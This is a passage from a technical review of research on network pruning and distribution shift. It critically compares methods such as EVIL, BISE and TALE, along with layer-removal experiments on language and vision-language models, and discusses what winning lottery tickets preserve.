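‖m‖₀ · (α/2) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

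With α = 0.2, EVIL swaps up to 20% of the kept weights at first and almost none by the end. It restores weights that have little to do with the environment, whether or not they help to predict the label.

Huang and colleagues tested EVIL on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with several environments each. They trained a ResNet-50 on all but one environment and tested it on the one left out. Ordinary dense training averaged 63.8 over seven datasets. The sparse methods averaged:

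| Sparsity | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 59.0 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| SparseIRM, which learns the mask during training | 60.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| EVIL | 62.7 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 63.7 |

MRM beats dense training by at most 0.4 points. All three methods do worse than dense training at 20% sparsity, which is odd if light pruning mainly removes misleading features. EVIL's 2.5-point lead at 60% sparsity is more convincing, but its size depends on the dense baseline. On PACS, one of the seven datasets, EVIL scores 86.0, while the paper reports the dense network's score as 83.3 in one table and 85.5 in another, so EVIL's lead there is either 2.7 or 0.5 points.

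Another experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence for the mechanism. When they replaced the environment loss with the label loss but kept the swapping, accuracy fell on every dataset, so information about the environments does seem to help the search.

They also applied EVIL to CLIP's image encoder, with a linear layer in place of the text encoder. Compared with full fine-tuning, EVIL raised the score under shift from 61.3 to 62.5 on ImageNet variants, from 35.0 to 37.4 on photographs from wildlife cameras, and from 39.2 to 41.2 on satellite images. Its scores on familiar images were 0.3 to 0.7 points lower. However, full fine-tuning is a weak baseline for CLIP's robustness. The ImageNet result is also harder to interpret because ImageNet has no environment labels of its own.

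### Can a mask alone remove a bias?

EVIL trains the weights and the mask together, so it can't show what deletion does by itself. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of an ordinary biased network fixed and learned which whole neurons or filters to remove. Removing whole units gives the search far fewer choices than masking single weights, so success is better evidence that the original network contained an unbiased subnetwork.

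Their method, BISE, needs to know which training examples go against the misleading cue, and gives them much more weight. With C classes and a share ρ of examples that follow the cue, the weights are

1 / (Cρ) for an example that follows the cue, and (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)) for one that goes against it.

With ten classes and ρ = 99%, these are about 0.1 and 90. BISE also trains a small classifier to recognise the cue from the network's internal vectors and penalises masks that make this easy.

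On digits with misleading background colours, BISE raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 88.9% to 96.1% when 99% of training images followed the colour cue, and from 66.1% to 90.8% when 99.7% did. Pruning filters by magnitude never beat the dense network. So even if unbiased subnetworks exist, removing the smallest weights is not a reliable way to find them.

BISE failed when a different cue was very strong. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the type of image corruption correlates with the class, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of images followed the cue. When 99.5% did, it scored 21.9%, compared with 22.0% for the dense network. Fine-tuning the subnetwork then raised accuracy to 34.2%, so the remaining filters could support a better solution, but BISE couldn't find one in the existing weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive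 Weight Pruning*, had already warned that strong spurious correlations can make such searches fail, and that most earlier evidence for unbiased subnetworks relied on unbiased examples.

BISE's results depend partly on an unbiased validation set, which De Moura Matos and colleagues used, when one was available, to pick the best mask. For a BERT model that detects toxic comments, BISE raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.6% to 80.4% with this set, but only to 67.9% without it.

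All of these searches use some knowledge of the shift:

| Search | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' coloured digits | Data from the test distribution |
| EVIL | The environment of each training example |
| BISE | The cue in each training example, or a guess at it from a briefly trained model |
| Si and colleagues' debiased LXMERT | How often each answer occurs for each type of question |

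Pruning helps much less without such knowledge. When De Moura Matos and colleagues pruned without the reweighting or the penalty, accuracy on coloured digits rose only from 88.9% to 91.9%, and they still used an unbiased validation set to choose the mask. LXMERT gained little or nothing when Si and colleagues applied pruning across the whole model with an ordinary loss.

### Some layers may distort unfamiliar inputs

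In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) improved language models on particular tasks by deleting whole layers, without retraining. Their method, TALE, deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on validation examples from the task, and repeats this until no deletion helps.

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, argue that this works because the tasks are unfamiliar to the model. Each transformer layer adds an update Δ to the vector h that it receives:

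hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Δₗ(hₗ)

Training adjusts each layer's update to suit the vectors that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs may produce vectors with unusual lengths or distances between them, and some layers' updates may make the mismatch worse. Deleting such a layer removes its update. If this account is right, deleting layers should help only on unfamiliar inputs and should bring their vectors closer to the familiar pattern.

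### The regression experiment

Sharma and colleagues first tested this in a setting where they could control the shift exactly. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict y for a new x from prompts containing points on a line y = ax + b. In training, a and b were between −1 and 1, and the tests used wider ranges.

TALE found no layer worth deleting on familiar lines. When a and b ranged from −2 to 2, deleting layers lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. The same pruned model had nearly 1,500 times the full model's error on familiar lines, so the deleted layers were useful there.

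Pruning's benefit is small compared with the harm from the shift. Doubling the range raised the full model's error about 5,000-fold, from 0.000008 to 0.0405, and pruning removed only 15% of the new error. Pruning didn't help until the range was about 1.6 times the original.

The changes in the vectors fit the explanation better. Sharma and colleagues measured the distance from the last token's vector to the earlier ones at each layer. When they trained on coefficients between −1 and 1 and tested between 1 and 2, the distances were too large, and pruning reduced them. When they swapped the two ranges, the distances were too small, and pruning increased them. This counts against the idea that pruning simply shrinks the model's internal values.

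### Does the same thing happen in large language models?

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two text-only models on mathematics. They treated the MATH500 problem set as familiar, and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) as shifted:

| | Full model | After TALE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 87.5 | no deletion helped |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 36.7 | 44.1 |
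| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MATH500 | 94.0 | no deletion helped |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, BoolQ | 93.0 | 94.0 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the comparison between familiar and shifted data is imperfect because the Llama model's fine-tuning data included the MATH500 problems themselves, each repeated ten times. The first row therefore shows only that deletion doesn't help on problems the model was trained on, which is a much weaker result than no gain on new problems of a familiar kind.

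It is also unclear which part of MMLU the scores refer to. Sharma and colleagues describe the rise from 36.7 to 44.1 in the text as a result on the full exam, but label it in the results table as the mathematics part. If the label is right, the main result is hard to call a response to distribution shift, because elsewhere they treat MMLU's mathematics questions as close to the model's familiar data.

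Either way, 36.7% is a low score on a test where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning may have damaged abilities the model already had, and deleting layers may have undone some of that damage. Comparing these models with the original Llama, both intact and with the same layers deleted, would help check this.

TALE also chose the layers using validation examples from the shifted task, so its mask, like the one for the coloured digits, came from the shifted data. The result is useful to someone who has a few hundred labelled examples of a new task, but it doesn't show that pruning makes a model robust to shifts nobody has seen.

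### Is distorted geometry really the cause?

In the Llama model, distances between vectors were larger for MMLU than for MATH500 from about layer 14 onwards, and TALE brought the vectors closer together. To find out how layers might cause this, Sharma and colleagues approximated each layer by a matrix and measured how much the matrix lengthened the vectors. Layer 3 lengthened them by a median factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on questions about religion.

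That looks like the predicted distortion, but TALE didn't delete layer 3. Layer 25, which it did delete, lengthened the vectors for religion questions by a factor of only 1.09. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the deleted layers do harm by lengthening nearly every vector slightly, so the effect builds up. They checked this in only a few layers.

They also tried to test the cause directly by leaving a layer in place and inserting a matrix after it that approximately reversed its effect. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, the full model scored 36.0%, deleting layer 23 gave 37.8%, and reversing it gave 37.5%. But reversing a layer is nearly the same as deleting it, so we would expect similar scores whatever the layer was doing wrong. The gains are also tiny, since the 1.8-point rise from deleting the layer is only about five more right answers out of 270.

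Gradually reducing one layer's update from full strength to zero raised accuracy on MMLU from 36.7% to 38.9%, with a small dip on the way. This makes it less likely that the gain is a side effect of cutting a layer out, but doesn't show that the update was harmful because of the distances it created.

### Layer removal in vision-language models

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest multimodal experiment in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, switching off the attention part of one language-model layer at a time. In LLaVA-Next, switching off the right layer improved performance by more than 5% on 54.1% of the tasks in a college-level benchmark. But with 32 layers to choose from and small tasks, some improvements of that size would occur by chance.

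They therefore also picked the layer using 10, 15 or 20 labelled examples and tested it on the remaining questions. Averaged over ten tasks, LLaVA-Next gained 3.9, 5.4 and 2.7 points respectively. Qwen2-VL gained 1.7 points with 10 examples and 1.4 with 15, but lost 0.3 with 20. The largest gain was 16.6 points, which Qwen2-VL achieved with 15 examples on questions about maps, but its gain on that task was zero with 20 examples. The size of the steps between scores suggests that the task has about 42 questions, so 16.6 points would be seven questions.

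Liu, Wei and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models did poorly, so the averages don't apply to tasks in general. Their explanation is that each layer is a compromise between the many pre-training tasks and may therefore interfere with some of them, which doesn't require distribution shift. The experiment supports the idea that a layer can hurt performance on a particular task, but it doesn't compare familiar with shifted data or measure distances between vectors.

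### Pruning may remove features that few examples need

The main explanation for harm is that pruning keeps what matters for the average example. Suppose a model needs some feature for a share q of the test questions and gets all of them wrong without it. Removing the feature then costs

loss in accuracy = q × accuracy on the questions that need it

If q is 0.5% on familiar data, the loss is at most half a point, which is usually within the drop allowed for a relaxed winning ticket. But the loss could be as much as 50 points if q is 50% on shifted data.

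Scores that depend on the L2 norm of a weight's input, such as Wanda's, can have this problem too. If one input is active on every token and another is equally strong when active but active on only one token in a hundred, the second has a tenth of the norm, so a weight on it would have to be ten times larger to get the same score.

There is reasonable evidence that pruning harms performance on some classes and groups more than others. According to De Moura Matos and colleagues, earlier studies found that pruned networks tend to do worse on underrepresented or complex classes and groups. Hooker and colleagues also found that pruning affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. But ImageNet's classes have similar numbers of images, so rarity can't be the main reason there. Some classes may be harder to tell apart.

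BISE's results suggest that pruning doesn't have to harm rare groups. The toxic-comment model became much more accurate on its worst group after pruning, because the search gave rare combinations more weight. The original model must have contained features useful for that group. Whether pruning keeps or removes such features therefore depends heavily on the loss or score that guides it.

For multimodal models, Si and colleagues' results on VQA-VS indirectly test whether pruning removes rare features, because the dataset's shifted questions are those with unusual answers. At 90% sparsity with an ordinary loss, LXMERT's score fell by about 5 points on both familiar and shifted questions, so pruning did little extra harm on questions with rare answers. This doesn't rule out the loss of rare features, because a model may need only common features to give an unusual answer, such as a general ability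 to recognise green when asked the colour of a green banana.

The spectral-filter account of quantised CLIP is a relative of this explanation, with fine visual detail in place of rare features.

### What does a winning ticket preserve?

So far, we have assumed that pruning can keep or delete features one at a time. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies networks small enough to check this. Most of its examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons. The task is to detect whether at least one of several groups of four yes/no variables is all "yes".

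The network first mixes the variables with a matrix C₀ and then applies its hidden weights W₁. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ shows how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each original variable. A neuron that detects a group of four variables ends up with positive entries in C₁ for all four. Bebchuk and Shavit measure how far a neuron is from this pattern by counting the entries that have the wrong sign or are too small. For example, (0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.6) has a distance of one because only −0.1 is negative.

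They found that winning tickets correspond to places in C₁ that are already close to a useful pattern before training. Training completes some of these patterns and abandons others, especially on neurons that already carry several. In one run at 75% sparsity, the accuracies were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained weights with the mask, no retraining | 72.5% |
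| Starting weights with the mask, no training | 85.6% |
| Ticket after retraining | 96.3% |

Surprisingly, the mask works better on the untrained weights than on the trained ones. The mask has such large effects because each entry of C₁ is a sum over many weights. For an invented example, suppose C₀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a neuron has weights (0.6, 0.4). Its row in C₁ is (1.0, 0.2), so it responds mainly to the first variable. Removing the smaller weight changes the row to (0.6, 0.6), which weakens the response to the first variable and triples the response to the second.

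If large models also spread features over many weights, deleting a weight would change several features at once, and some might become stronger. It would rarely remove just a misleading cue or just a rare feature. That could help explain why the effects of pruning under shift are so hard to predict.

In Bebchuk and Shavit's experiments, retraining often rebuilt the same pattern on a different neuron. A ticket can therefore match the dense network's accuracy without preserving its exact solution, so the two may behave differently on shifted data. The experiments don't measure this, and Bebchuk and Shavit caution that their findings may not carry over to more realistic settings. Their networks also start from random weights, so it is uncertain how much applies to a pre-trained model.

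### Which explanations have researchers tested on multimodal models?

Only the idea of an unbiased subnetwork has been tested directly on models that combine images and text. Si and colleagues found less biased subnetworks in LXMERT, VisualBERT and mPLUG, but the large gains were on VQA-CP v2. On VQA-VS, pruning with an ordinary loss helped only when they limited it to LXMERT's language part. EVIL also tests the idea on CLIP's image encoder, but without the text encoder.

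The idea that some layers distort unfamiliar inputs comes mostly from work on text-only models and a small regression network. Experiments on LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 show that switching off a layer can help on selected tasks, but not why. Measuring the distances between vectors in those models, on familiar and shifted questions, would be a useful next step and would take fairly little compute.

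The idea that pruning removes rare features is also borrowed, mainly from research on image classifiers. The VQA-VS scores don't show the extra harm this idea predicts, but they measure performance on rare answers rather than rare features. Bebchuk and Shavit's account of what a ticket preserves is even further from multimodal models, and for now it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining how these models respond to pruning.
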